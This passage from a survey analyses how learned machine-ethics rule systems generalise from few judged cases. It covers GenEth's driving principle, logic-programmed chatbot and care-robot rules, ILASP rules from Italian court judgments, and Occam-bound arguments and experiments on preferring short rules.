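The ethicist extends the vocabulary further when verdicts clash. In one case, a dose would bring a large benefit and the system should notify. The scores are the same as in the case of slight comfort, but the verdict is the opposite, so the ethicist widens the scale for benefit. Another clash arises when a patient doesn't respond to the reminder, and the ethicist adds a new feature, interaction with the patient.

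The program learns as MedEthEx does, by raising lower bounds and adding clauses. Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a single duty whose differential runs from −2 to 2. One judged case, with a differential of 2, raises the bound by one step to −1. This excludes the reversed case, whose differential is −2, so the program stops. But the rule still ranks an action above another that is exactly as good. The program needs further cases to exclude such ties, so Anderson and Anderson call its verdicts on unjudged cases provisional.

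### Six cases on the road

In the driving dilemma, the driver is speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something, and the car must either take control or leave it with the driver. The ethicist names five duties: preventing collisions, staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. The table gives the preferable action's differentials in that order.

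| Case | Situation | Preferable action | Collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object is ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane | leave the driver | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | take control | 0, 2, −2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | The driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | leave the driver | 0, 0, 2, −2, 2 |
| 4 | A bale of hay is ahead, a vehicle is close behind, the driver can't change lanes and starts to brake | take control | 1, 0, −2, 0, 4 |
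| 5 | The driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | take control | 0, 0, −2, 4, 0 |
| 6 | A person is ahead, the driver can't change lanes and hasn't begun to brake | take control | 0, 0, −2, 0, 2 |

In every case, taking control scores −1 on autonomy and leaving the driver alone scores +1, a difference of 2 in favor of leaving the driver alone.

After case 1, GenEth has the rule "autonomy at least −1". Case 2 contradicts this rule, because the car should take control even though autonomy is at −2. GenEth then produces two clauses, "lane at least 1" and "lane and autonomy each at least −1".

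Case 3 adds speed and harm as features but doesn't change the principle, which already leaves the driver alone without taking the passenger into account. At this stage the program treats someone rushing to hospital exactly like someone who has moved into a clear lane, because both drivers want to keep control and are no worse at staying in the lane.

### Stopping after the bale of hay

In case 4, sudden braking would make the vehicle behind hit the driver's car. Taking control scores −1 on collision and +2 on harm, while leaving the driver alone scores −2 on both. Taking control is therefore better by 1 on collision and 4 on harm. A person explaining the verdict would presumably mention the harm.

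GenEth covers the case with a clause about collisions. After four cases it ranks one action above another if any of the following holds:

- lane is at least 1;
- lane is at least −1, autonomy at least −1 and harm at least −3;
- collision is at least 1.

Case 6 was not yet in the training set, so it can serve as a test. The car is heading for a person and the driver has not begun to brake. Taking control has no advantage on lane or collision, because the ethicist scored danger to a person under harm and gave collision a 0. It also has a differential of −2 on autonomy, so it satisfies none of the clauses. Leaving the driver alone has differentials of 0, 0, 2, 0, −2, which satisfy the middle clause. The four-case principle therefore ranks leaving the driver alone above taking control (own arithmetic).

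Anderson and Anderson say one advantage of GenEth is that it can justify an action by citing the clause behind it and the cases that produced the clause. Here those cases are the driver who moved safely into a clear lane and the driver speeding to hospital. GenEth would trace the clause to its cases correctly, but a safe change of lanes doesn't justify letting a car run into someone.

Now consider a rival with the following clauses:

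- lane is at least 1;
- lane, autonomy and harm are each at least −1;
- harm is at least 1.

This rule set also fits the four cases with five bounds. In case 6 it ranks taking control above leaving the driver alone, because the harm differential is 2, and it does not also give the reverse ranking (own arithmetic). No rule set in GenEth's language fits the four cases with fewer than five bounds, so a learner that only counted bounds would have no reason to choose one of the two over the other.

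By the same arithmetic, exactly 400 rule sets with five bounds fit the four cases, so they all tie. Each has one clause for weaving drivers, one for the hay bale and one for cases 1 and 3 together. They differ in how high each bound is, whether the hay bale clause uses collision or harm, and whether the clause for cases 1 and 3 bounds harm or collision. Between them, they give every possible answer on case 6.

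| Result in case 6 | Rule sets (of 400) |
|---|---|
| only leaving the driver alone ranks higher | 144 |
| only taking control ranks higher | 64 |
| each action ranks above the other | 96 |
| neither action ranks above the other | 96 |

Only 64 of the 400 rule sets give the ethicist's verdict and nothing else. The count isn't a probability, since a learner doesn't pick a rule set at random, but it shows how little of the answer came from the four judgments.

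### How GenEth chose collision

GenEth's stated aim is a "most general specification", but generality does not break the tie in any obvious way. After case 4, the differentials for collision and harm both range from −4 to 4. A lower bound of 1 on either one admits four of the nine values, and the program has to raise either bound five steps from the minimum to reach 1. Neither clause is more general than the other, because some situations satisfy only the collision clause and others satisfy only the harm clause.

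Anderson and Anderson don't give a rule for breaking such ties. Collision comes first in their list of duties, and the program may simply have taken the first duty that worked. If so, an ethicist who had listed harm first would have gotten a principle about harm from the same four verdicts.

Generality does explain the harm bound of −3 in the middle clause. The clause had to exclude the reverse of case 4, where harm is −4, and −3 is the lowest bound that does so. GenEth would therefore probably not have found the rival above even if it had used harm for the hay bale. It would have combined "harm at least 1" with the looser bound of −3, and the resulting rule set ranks each action above the other in case 6 (own arithmetic). A clear and correct answer there requires both a harm clause and a stricter bound in the middle clause, and none of the four cases makes the stricter bound necessary.

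Case 5 does not help separate the four-case principle from its rival. Neither contains a bound on speed, so both leave the reckless speeder alone. The program could not learn from cases 5 and 6 until the ethicist had judged them.

### The principle from all six cases

With all six cases, GenEth returns five clauses. One action ranks above another if its differentials satisfy any of them:

| Clause | Condition |
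|---|---|
| 1 | lane at least 1 |
| 2 | collision at least 1 |
| 3 | harm at least 1 |
| 4 | speed at least 1 and harm at least −1 |
| 5 | lane, autonomy, speed and harm each at least −1 |

Anderson and Anderson read this as a set of sensible priorities: staying in one's lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. The principle's missing clause about harm came from Case 6.

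However, the principle still includes clause 2, about collisions, which is no longer needed to fit the cases. Case 4 has a harm differential of 4, so clause 3 covers it too. Without clause 2, the principle would still fit all six cases, with eight bounds instead of nine (own arithmetic).

Seven bounds are enough, in fact. The following rule set fits all six cases, and no shorter one does (own arithmetic):

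- lane is at least 1;
- harm is at least 1;
- speed is at least 3;
- lane, autonomy and harm are each at least −1, and speed is at least −3.

GenEth therefore didn't return the shortest rule set here. A clause that requires a speed advantage of 3 covers fewer situations than one that requires an advantage of 1 and no great harm, so the published principle seems to result from a preference for generality. If a driver is only mildly speeding and the ethicist gives this half the score of case 5, taking control has differentials of 0, 0, −2, 2, 0. The system would take control of the car under the published principle, but under the shorter one it would leave this driver alone and intervene only when the speeding is extreme. Many people would find the shorter rule at least as reasonable, and the six judged cases support both.

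### A driver who swerves to avoid a person

None of the six cases has a conflict between staying in the lane and protecting someone. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a person who has stepped into the road, and the automated control would stay in the lane if it took over. Taking control then scores +1 on lane, −1 on autonomy and −2 on harm, and leaving the driver alone scores the opposite on each. The differentials for taking control are 0, 2, −2, 0, −4.

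Clause 1 ranks taking control above leaving the driver alone because taking control is better at staying in the lane. Clause 3 ranks them the other way because leaving the driver alone prevents the harm. The final principle therefore ranks each action above the other (own arithmetic). The four-case principle is even worse because it only favors taking control, which means hitting the person.

It isn't clear what a car should do when the principle prefers each of two actions to the other. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a system that sorts its possible actions by the principle and may choose any that come out equally preferable. If the sorting treats mutual preference as a tie, the system could pick either action, including the one that kills someone to keep the car in its lane.

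They also expect the principle to define a transitive relation, so if one action ranks above a second and the second above a third, the first must rank above the third. The relation defined by the driving principle is not transitive. Suppose the car could also brake within the lane, which would score 0 on harm. With autonomy left aside, holding the lane at speed ranks above swerving by clause 1, and swerving ranks above braking by clause 3, but holding the lane at speed does not rank above braking (own arithmetic). The result of a sort could then depend on which pairs the program compared first.

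The published principle gives contradictory verdicts in many cases besides the swerving driver's. If taking control always costs 2 on autonomy, as in the six cases, the other four differentials can combine in 3,645 ways. The principle gives a single verdict in 1,070 of them and ranks each action above the other in the remaining 2,575, about 71% (own arithmetic). These combinations would not be equally common on real roads, and many may never occur. Still, three of the five clauses need only a small advantage on one duty, whatever the loss on the others, so whenever lane, collision and harm conflict, two clauses favor opposite actions.

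Anderson and Anderson favour GenEth over decision trees, which also produce readable rules, partly because the rule from a tree covers fewer cases outside the training set. But coverage is a doubtful measure of quality here. A principle can rank each of the two actions in an unjudged dilemma above the other, so more coverage can mean more contradictions.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated the principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a program's answers to questions about dilemmas with ethicists' answers. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from the four domains. They agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

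One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, about 85% (own arithmetic). That is still high agreement, but the claim about majorities is less secure than it sounds. The five were unanimous on 17 questions and divided on 11. No question had more than two dissenters, so the 17 dissenting answers must have come from six questions with two dissenters and five with one. Because the ethicist never dissented, the other four split evenly on those six questions.

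Anderson and Anderson call the majority agreement on all 28 questions a consensus. But an even split among the outsiders looks much like the disagreement that, under their own policy, machines should leave alone. The most disputed domain was the refusal of treatment, which is MedEthEx's dilemma. They reply that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive domain, and that agreement was clearer in the other three.

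Hooker and Kim object to the general policy, arguing that a machine sometimes has to choose and that not choosing is itself a choice. The driving dilemma illustrates their point because one of its two options is to leave the driver in control, so a car that makes no decision has taken that option.

Of the test's 28 questions, 17 (about 60%) were training cases. Every rule set that fits the training cases gives the same answers to these questions as GenEth, so 85 of the 140 answers could not favour one rival rule set over another. The other 55 could in principle. If all 17 answers that disagreed with GenEth were on new cases, agreement on those cases was 38 out of 55, or 69%, and if none were, it was 100% (own arithmetic).

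The driving part had only two new questions. In one, the driver is alone with a bale of hay ahead and starts to brake, with no mention of a vehicle behind. If braking is enough to avoid the bale, the two actions differ only on autonomy and the differentials are the same as in case 1, so all rivals agree again. The other question, about a driver who mildly exceeds the speed limit, can separate the rivals. At least with the scores assumed above, the car takes control under the published principle but not under the seven-bound rival. Anderson and Anderson don't print the scores they used. If they were the same, most of the ethicists agreed with the published principle, which is evidence against the shorter one.

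A test of this kind can reject a rival rule only if it includes a question on which the rivals differ. No question involved a driver who leaves the lane to save a person, so the ethicists' high agreement is compatible with the contradiction in that case. A multiple-choice answer also shows only which action the ethicist prefers, not the reason. An ethicist who answers "take control" for the hay bale may be thinking of the harm, and would still agree with a program whose clause is about collisions.

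Anderson and Anderson suggest that rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer would raise the agreement, and it probably would. But those are the features GenEth already has, and wording that draws an ethicist's attention to them makes the ethicist less likely to mention one that the program lacks.

### More cases

Anderson and Anderson say that the driving principle came from relatively few cases, that it doesn't cover everything an assisted driving system should do, and that more cases would probably refine it. The six cases partly support this. The principle learned from four cases would have let a car run into a person. Case 6 exposed the error, and the program corrected the principle without anyone rewriting a clause by hand.

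According to Anderson and Anderson, GenEth also prompts the ethicist for cases in which the other action would be preferable, cases that contradict earlier verdicts, and duties or combinations of duties that the principle does not yet contain. After the hay bale case, the principle already included harm, in its middle clause, but not speed. A request for missing duties would therefore have led to something like case 5, on which the rival collision and harm principles agree. A request for a missing combination might have led to case 6, but GenEth does not compare rival principles and look for a case on which they disagree.

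A single verdict on the swerving driver would remove only some of the principle's contradictions. Suppose the ethicist judges that the car should leave the driver alone. Clause 1 must then stop covering that case, and the smallest change that does this is adding "harm at least −3". The principle now gives only the right answer for that case. But if the person in the road would suffer a less severe injury, with a harm differential of −2, the amended clause 1 still ranks taking control higher while clause 3 ranks it lower. The number of combinations with contradictory answers falls from 2,575 to 2,395 (own arithmetic). Further verdicts could remove more, and a well-chosen verdict on slight harm would remove more than this one on severe harm did, but someone has to know which cases to judge.

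The search gets harder as the number of ethical features grows. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later use of GenEth in which the principle takes account of eight features, among them keeping commitments, staying ready for use and preventing immobility, and continually re-evaluates the available actions. Even if each of the eight differentials could take only five values, they would combine in 390,625 ways (own arithmetic). That is too many for an ethicist to check one by one, whereas all 18 cases of a refused treatment can be checked in an afternoon.

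## Company codes and court judgments: learned rules with exceptions

MedEthEx and GenEth compare two actions and return the better one. Other programs judge one action at a time, such as a message in a customer-service chat, and learn rules for when it is unethical. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) describes a learner of this kind for a chatbot that should follow its company's code of ethics. Such codes contain general requirements such as honesty or confidentiality, and employees have to work out what these forbid in a given conversation. The learner is meant to learn the detailed rules from answers that a trainer has judged.

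Those rules describe only what is unethical, so the program also needs a verdict on messages that no rule mentions.

### What the program concludes when it knows nothing

Most ethical rules have exceptions. Dyoub and her co-authors therefore write theirs in answer set programming (ASP), a logic language suited to *default rules*, which hold unless something shows an exception. The exceptions enter through "not", in the sense of "not provable", which logicians call *negation as failure*. Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2020), in *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents*, illustrate it with a chatbot that recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight:

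`unethical(A) :- answer(A), claim(A), not verifiedcertificate(A).`

An answer is unethical if it makes a claim that no verified scientific certificate supports. If the program has only the fact that the answer makes a claim, it finds no certificate and concludes that the answer is unethical. If someone then adds the certificate, the program withdraws the conclusion, whereas in classical logic a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion.

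A second rule covers everything else:

`ethical(A) :- answer(A), not unethical(A).`

The program now counts any answer as ethical unless it can show that the answer is unethical, so anything the rules don't cover is permitted. Suppose the chatbot has only these two rules and gives a customer someone else's home address. The message makes no claim about a product, so the first rule doesn't apply and the program classifies the message as ethical, as it would "good morning". When the program classifies an answer as unethical, it can show the user the claim and the missing certificate as its reasons, but when it classifies an answer as ethical, the only reason it can give is that no rule applied.

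Not knowing about a certificate counts against the answer under one default, while not having a rule counts in its favour under the other. ASP doesn't force the second choice, because it also has a stronger negation that holds only when the program can derive the opposite. A company could require a positive reason for calling a message acceptable and send the rest to a supervisor. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, mention "probably unknown" as a possible verdict, but the rule above cannot produce it. The second default is understandable, since most things a chatbot says are harmless and a supervisor would otherwise have to approve even greetings.

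It does make small errors serious, though. *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules* includes a confidentiality rule learned from a case in which an employee tells one client about another without checking whether the first may know. The printed rule has one variable wrong, so it classifies telling client 2 about client 2 as unethical if client 1 is not authorised to hear the information. This is almost certainly a misprint, but a program that ran the rule as printed would reject that harmless message and, by default, accept the leak to client 1.

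### Six judged answers

The customer-service example uses ILED, an ILP system that takes the cases one at a time and revises its rules when they fail. The rules can refer to whether an answer lacks supporting evidence, exploits emotions, or spreads a false belief. The table shows the six cases in order, with the rules that Dyoub and her co-authors give after each.

| Case | What the trainer records | Verdict | An answer is now unethical if |
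|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no evidence ("healthy way to lose weight") | unethical | it is an answer |
| 2 | evidence | acceptable | it lacks evidence |
| 3 | exploits emotions, false belief ("without our product you become fat") | unethical | unchanged |
| 4 | exploits emotions, no false belief | acceptable | it lacks evidence, or it spreads a false belief |
| 5 | neither emotions nor false belief | acceptable | unchanged |
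| 6 | exploits emotions, false belief | unethical | it lacks evidence, or it spreads a false belief and exploits emotions |

After one case, the learned rule forbids the chatbot from saying anything, because no acceptable answer has come up yet and ILED has no reason to add a condition. Case 2 contains an acceptable answer, so ILED adds the condition that evidence is missing, the only feature that case 1 has and case 2 doesn't.

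The third step is inconsistent, because the rule after case 2 requires missing evidence and stays the same after case 3, where the trainer records nothing about evidence. Negation as failure could explain this. If the program presumes that there is no evidence whenever none is recorded, the rule covers case 3. But no evidence is recorded in cases 4 and 5 either, and the trainer accepts both answers. The presumption would therefore make the rule about missing evidence, which stays in the table to the end, wrongly condemn both answers, while without the presumption the rule does not cover case 3.

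The table makes more sense without the presumption, because ILED collects only two conditions from case 3, the emotional appeal and the false belief. Case 3 then needs its own rule, which could be "exploits emotions", "spreads a false belief", or both together. Case 4 rules out the first. ILED's rules now include "spreads a false belief", the shorter and more general of the remaining two.

Neither of the last two cases can separate those two, because both features are absent in case 5 and present in case 6. Yet after case 6 the printed rule has narrowed to "false belief and exploits emotions". Dyoub and her co-authors say the system revises a rule when it fails to cover a new case, but "spreads a false belief" already covered case 6. They give no reason for the change.

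Three yes/no features make eight kinds of answer. The six cases cover four of them, since case 5 repeats case 2 and case 6 repeats case 3 on these features. None of the allowed conditions can make a bad answer acceptable, so case 1 also settles the other three kinds in which evidence is missing. The one remaining kind is an answer that spreads a false belief without exploiting emotions, and for which nobody has recorded a lack of evidence (own arithmetic). The rules after case 4 and the rules after case 6 give different verdicts on this kind.

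Suppose a customer asks about a boiler part and the chatbot calmly replies, falsely, that no other company's part will work. The rules learned after four cases classify this reply as unethical, but the final rules don't, so it counts as ethical by default.

The chatbot starts with a hand-written rule against incorrect answers, and a false claim also lacks evidence. Either would be grounds to reject the reply "without our product you become fat", but only if somebody records that it is incorrect or unsupported. The trainer recorded neither, though the reply is presumably both.

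### What the company's code forbids

The chatbot is supposed to learn three rules. It should not call a product healthy without significant evidence. It may appeal to customers' emotions, but it should not evoke rage, fear or sadness to manipulate them. And it should not spread the false belief that only a certain product can save them.

The third prohibition does not depend on emotions, so the shorter rule printed after case 4 matches it, but the longer rule at the end of the table does not.

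No rule in this vocabulary expresses the second prohibition. The only feature available is "exploits emotions", and in case 4 the trainer accepted an answer that has it. If the feature means manipulation, as its name suggests, that verdict contradicts the code. If it means any emotional appeal, the verdict is right, but the feature doesn't distinguish a cheerful advertisement from a threatening one. An insurance company's chatbot might tell an anxious customer, truthfully and in detail, how a family lost its home, to get her to sign tonight. The message creates no false belief, and the program would accept it as it accepted case 4.

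More judged cases would not help, because the insurance message and case 4 have the same description. The trainer would have to add a feature, such as "evokes fear in order to manipulate". Unlike GenEth, ILED does not prompt the trainer for a new feature. It takes the list of allowed conditions as an input, so the trainer has to notice that a feature is missing.

The 2020 work on transparent agents has a smaller example in which the cases do settle the rule. It has five judged cases and two features, whether the answer makes a claim and whether it has a certificate. After three cases, "makes a claim" and "has no certificate" each fit as the rule for unacceptable answers, and ILED returns the second. The fourth answer, a claim with a certificate, is acceptable, which rules out "makes a claim" on its own. The fifth has neither a claim nor a certificate and is also acceptable, so ILED adds the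 other condition and reaches the intended rule, "makes a claim and has no certificate". Two features allow only four kinds of answer, and the trainer judged all four, so any learner that fits the cases would end up with an equivalent rule (own arithmetic).

*Learning Answer Set Programming Rules* describes a different learner, XHAIL, which keeps as few conditions as it can while covering the examples. In the paper's main example, employees attract customers with sensitive slogans, such as "environmentally friendly", that are irrelevant to the customer's request. The three unethical answers are irrelevant and contain a sensitive slogan, while the two acceptable answers are relevant and contain no slogan. Either condition alone would fit all five answers, but the printed rule keeps both (own check).

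The company wants the rule to require both conditions. A customer who asks about packaging waste may well be told that a product is environmentally friendly, and a rule with only "sensitive slogan" would condemn that answer. If "irrelevant" were the only condition, even a remark about the weather would break the rule. The printed rule therefore captures the obligation, but neither the five cases nor XHAIL's preference for fewer conditions explains why it has both.

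### A care robot with two opposite defaults

Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, apply XHAIL to Hal, an imaginary robot in a care home. A human teacher, Robin, judges situations that are new to Hal. In the first example, a resident asks Hal to fetch her another resident's insulin, and that other resident may be diabetic. XHAIL learns from six judged cases that taking someone's insulin is unethical unless the program can show that the person is not diabetic. In the second example, a resident wants to go to the bar during the COVID-19 pandemic, and XHAIL learns that going out is unethical if the program can show that the resident is positive for the virus.

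When Hal knows nothing about the resident, the first rule forbids the action and the second allows it. Robin's verdicts support both defaults, since in the training data Robin judges the action unethical when nothing is recorded about diabetes and accepts it when nothing is recorded about infection. A reader could easily miss that the second rule lets an untested resident go to the bar, which is a serious decision.

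The second default causes trouble in the example Dyoub and her co-authors use to illustrate the rule. Sara asks Hal to take her to the gym. Hal remembers that she tested positive two days earlier, infers that going would be unethical, and refuses. But under the printed rule, an outing is unethical only if the resident is positive at that time. Nothing in the printed background knowledge carries a result forward, so the program cannot show that Sara is positive now, and the default permits the outing. In the training data, one resident is positive at time 2 and goes out at time 3, and Robin judges that this is not unethical.

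None of this work measures how often the rules are right about new cases. The first customer-service example came from a preliminary experiment with a small set of cases, and the researchers left a test in real chats for later. For XHAIL, Dyoub and her co-authors report running times of 1.7 seconds for the slogan rule and 9.4 seconds for three rules together. The 2020 work on transparent agents gives worked examples but no test figures. In 2021 Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues built the approach into an application that monitors customer-service chats for breaches of a company's code. The care robot work gives two worked cases, and the robot's designers call the shortage of training examples a big challenge. *Towards Practical Ethics for AI* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) also illustrates its framework with a couple of medical case studies. Worked examples show that a learner can produce a sensible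 rule, but their designers choose both the cases and the features.

### Rules from Italian judgments

Court judgments are a richer source of judged cases, because courts publish them with the facts and the outcome. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, use judgments to extend a program that applies parts of the Italian Criminal Code. They write the articles of the code in ASP by hand, reasoning that these must be exact, and use a learner only for rules that come from judges' decisions.

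The hand-written rules also use negation as failure. A theft counts as snatch theft if the thief used force on the object, unless the program can show violence against the person, which makes it robbery. If nobody has recorded such violence, the accused faces the lesser charge, a default that suits a criminal court, where the prosecution has to prove its case.

The learner, ILASP, returns a smallest set of rules that covers the examples. Each example lists the facts of a judgment, the conclusions that must follow and those that must not. Dovier and colleagues encoded about 22 judgments for each group of articles, and 70 for the largest group.

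ILASP counts a judgment as covered if the required conclusions appear in at least one of the program's answer sets, which are the scenarios that the rules allow. The program represents a vague term by several scenarios. For example, how tightly an object was attached to the victim's body helps to distinguish robbery from snatch theft, so the program produces a scenario for each of a range of levels of attachment. This is much more detailed than the single feature "exploits emotions", and it shows the judge the rival outcomes. But a rule set can then fit a robbery conviction even if it gives robbery at only one level, so more rule sets fit.

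Dovier and colleagues print one learned rule in full:

`damage(R, V) :- R != V; agent(R); agent(V); slap(R, V).`

In the learned rule, R is the offender and V is the victim, so the offender damages the victim if he slaps someone other than himself. A rival rule could add the condition that R intended to harm V, using a predicate that already appears in the program's hand-written rule on personal injury. The rival fits the same judgments if every slap in them was intentional, as one would expect in assault trials. The two rules give different results when a man gesturing wildly in an argument accidentally hits a bystander's face with his open hand, provided that whoever encodes the case enters it as a slap. The learned rule counts the blow as damage and the rival doesn't.

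The difference may not change the verdict, because damage is not itself a crime and the rule on personal injury already requires intent. But it would matter in any article that relied on damage alone.

ILASP would return the shorter rule, but the rival may not have been among its candidates. Dovier and colleagues define the candidates in two ways. They can write out each candidate rule, which they illustrate with the slap rule itself. Or they can list the predicates that may appear and let ILASP combine them, and in their example of this method the only predicate allowed as a condition is the slap. Neither example includes a candidate rule that mentions intent.

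They restrict the candidates for practical reasons. For the articles on beatings and personal injury, ILASP took 0.24 seconds with a prepared list of 21 rules. When they listed predicates instead, there were 93,996 candidate rules and the run took about nine minutes. For some other groups of articles, that method would have run out of memory. For theft and robbery, the prepared list has 11 rules, which can form at most $2^{11} = 2048$ rule sets (own arithmetic). A legal expert has therefore already made most of the choice among rivals by writing the list. That may well be better than leaving the choice to a preference for short rules, since the expert knows that intent matters. But a rule learned from such a list is weaker evidence of how judges reason, because it had few competitors.

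Dovier and colleagues take one precaution that the customer-service systems lack. In Italy, earlier judgments are only suggestions and do not become part of the code, so whenever a learned rule applies, the program adds a marker showing that the result relies on previous judgments. A lawyer can then check the rule. But if ILASP has learned a rule that is too narrow, or none, a case that the rule should have covered gets no marker.

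Judges also contradict one another. In 2008 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, classified neck pain as an illness, but in 2022 a court in Bari held that it is only pain. The answer determines whether an offender who caused neck pain is guilty of personal injury. Italian lawyers have maxims for such conflicts, but here the maxim that a later ruling prevails favours Bari, and the maxim that a higher court prevails favours the Court of Cassation. The program reports the contradiction and leaves the decision to a person.

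Dovier and colleagues report how long each stage of the learner took, but give no results on judgments kept out of training. They did check the hand-written articles against known verdicts and corrected the program where the two disagreed. The same databases could be used to test the learned rules, by withholding some judgments from training and checking whether the rules reproduce them.

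## Do shorter rule sets predict better? Arguments and experiments

Researchers in ILP have run tests of that kind on more than a thousand learning tasks, none of them legal or ethical. They withhold some examples and check how well the rules learned from the rest predict them. The results matter for MedEthEx and ILASP because the usual defence of returning the shortest rule set is that short rules predict better. A theorem older than the tests also supports that defence.

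### The Occam bound

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved a version of it in *Occam's razor* (1987), using Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning, now known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. Under this definition, a learner succeeds if, with high probability, the rule it returns is wrong on only a small share of new cases. They showed that a fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations is also a fast learner in this sense.

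The core of the proof is a short count. Suppose a rule is wrong on more than a share $e$ of all cases. The chance that it matches the verdict on one randomly drawn case is less than $1-e$, and the chance that it matches $m$ independent cases is less than $(1-e)^m$. If the learner chooses from a fixed class of $H$ rules, the chance that any bad rule fits all the cases is at most $H(1-e)^m$. This is no more than $d$ whenever

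$$m \geq \frac{\ln H + \ln(1/d)}{e}.$$

For a class of 1,000 rules, an error of at most 10% and a 5% risk of being misled, the formula requires 100 judged cases. With four cases, it gives an upper limit of 656 on the chance of being misled, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Even a single principle, written down before any case was judged, would need 30 matching verdicts to meet the same standard (own arithmetic).

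This theorem therefore gives no support to MedEthEx's four cases. They settled 12 of the other 14 verdicts only when combined with the assumption that a better score never counts against an action, and that assumption is not statistical evidence.

The bound depends on rule length through the size of the class. There are $2^L$ strings of $L$ bits, so a learner that considers only rules of 10 bits chooses from at most 1,024. With 20 bits the maximum is about a million, and the number of judged cases required rises from 100 to 169 (own arithmetic), or about seven more for each extra bit.

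### Why a small class matters more than a short rule

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, accepts the theorem but denies that it supports the razor. In his view, the proof works because the learner has searched a small set of rules, and considering only short rules is just one way to keep the set small. Suppose we number all possible rules and keep only those whose number is $m^{m^m}$, where $m$ is a prime no larger than the number of cases. With 100 cases, that leaves 25 rules, most of them enormously long. The chance that any of them with an error rate of 10% or more fits all 100 cases is below 0.07% (own arithmetic).

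For a more ordinary example, suppose the care robot records ten features instead of three. There are ten rules with exactly one condition and ten with exactly nine, one for each feature left out. A learner that commits to either class needs 53 cases (own arithmetic).

Daniel Herrmann made a similar point in 2020. He proved a close relative of the theorem which, read the same way, would be a reason to favour complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply to him in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025). Shalizi sympathises with much of their reply but thinks they are unfair to call Herrmann's "anti-Occam" algorithms ill-defined. He thinks these algorithms are well defined but depend on the language the rules are written in, as the original Occam algorithms do. The hospital's word "authorised" raised the same difficulty, because it made a two-condition rule as short as a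 one-condition rule.

Conversely, Board and Pitt showed in 1990 that for many classes of rules, as long as a rule can carry a list of exceptions, anything that is PAC learnable is also learnable by a method that finds short rules. In their result, the length of the rule depended on how much confidence the learner had to deliver. Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed that dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*. Learning and finding short rules are therefore closely linked in theory, but the link concerns what a method achieves as cases accumulate. It doesn't help anyone choose between "doctor" and "consent" after two cases.

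Two conditions of the bound are hard to meet in ethics. One is that someone must fix the class of rules before seeing the cases. GenEth's ethicist adds a new duty whenever the old ones can't account for a verdict, so the class grows in response to the cases. A count of the rules available at the end leaves out rules that use duties the ethicist might have added if the verdicts had been different.

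The other condition is that new cases must come independently from the same source as the old ones. Suppose one request in a thousand to the care robot comes from a neighbour, and the robot has the rule "consent" where the hospital intended "doctor and consent". Its error rate is then at most 0.1%, which is excellent by the bound's standard. If the hospital later opens a telephone line for the public, neighbours may make up half the requests, and the old cases guarantee nothing about the error rate on this new mixture.

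Shalizi also objects that the razor is about truth, whereas the theorem is about prediction. He points out that a model known to be false sometimes predicts better than the true one, for example when the true one needs more data than anyone has. The difference matters for an ethical rule, since "permitted if it is daytime" could predict the judge's verdicts quite well in a hospital where nearly all proper requests come by day.

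### Seven cost functions on 25 domains

Hocquette and Cropper ran the most direct test so far of whether minimising the size of a rule set improves prediction. Earlier comparisons used greedy search, so a poor result could have come from either the search or the cost function. Hocquette and Cropper extended the ILP system Popper to return a provably optimal rule set for each of seven cost functions, with no time limit. They then measured accuracy on examples left out of training.

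Their 25 domains contain more than 1,000 tasks. Popper's tasks included predicting which chemicals cause cancer in rodents, learning chess endgame patterns, working out the rules of games from records of play, and inferring text edits from examples that spreadsheet users had posted online. None of the domains involves ethical or legal judgments.

| What the learner minimises, in order of priority | Domains in which it ranked first, ties included |
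|---|---|
| all errors | 7 |
| all errors, then size | 15 |
| negatives wrongly covered, then positives missed | 4 |
| negatives wrongly covered, then positives missed, then size | 8 |
| positives missed, then negatives wrongly covered | 3 |
| positives missed, then negatives wrongly covered, then size | 5 |
| errors plus size (description length) | 10 |

In the table, adding size as the last criterion increases the number of first places in all three pairs, which seems to favour short rules, but the margins are small. Average accuracy was 88% for minimising errors alone, 87% for minimising errors and then size, and 83% for description length. Across the domains, the accuracies with and without the size criterion have a correlation of 1.00 in two of the pairs and 0.97 in the third.

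Accuracy rose in some domains and fell in others. When the learner minimised errors, also minimising size lowered accuracy by 4 points on the data about Alzheimer's drugs and raised it by 1 point on Zendo, a game in which one player invents a secret rule and the others try to discover it. When the learner gave priority to avoiding missed positives, also minimising size lowered accuracy by 8 points on NELL, a collection of facts about sports players and teams, and raised it by 3 points on the spreadsheet edits.

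Minimising size had a statistically significant effect on the artificial data but not on the real data. Hocquette and Cropper suggest that artificial datasets often have a simple rule built in, so a preference for short rules suits them, whereas real data are messier. The division isn't entirely clean, because minimising size helped most on the spreadsheet edits, which count as real data. Hocquette and Cropper attribute that gain to recursion. A rule that applies itself repeatedly can describe a long series of edits briefly, and the short version also works on longer texts.

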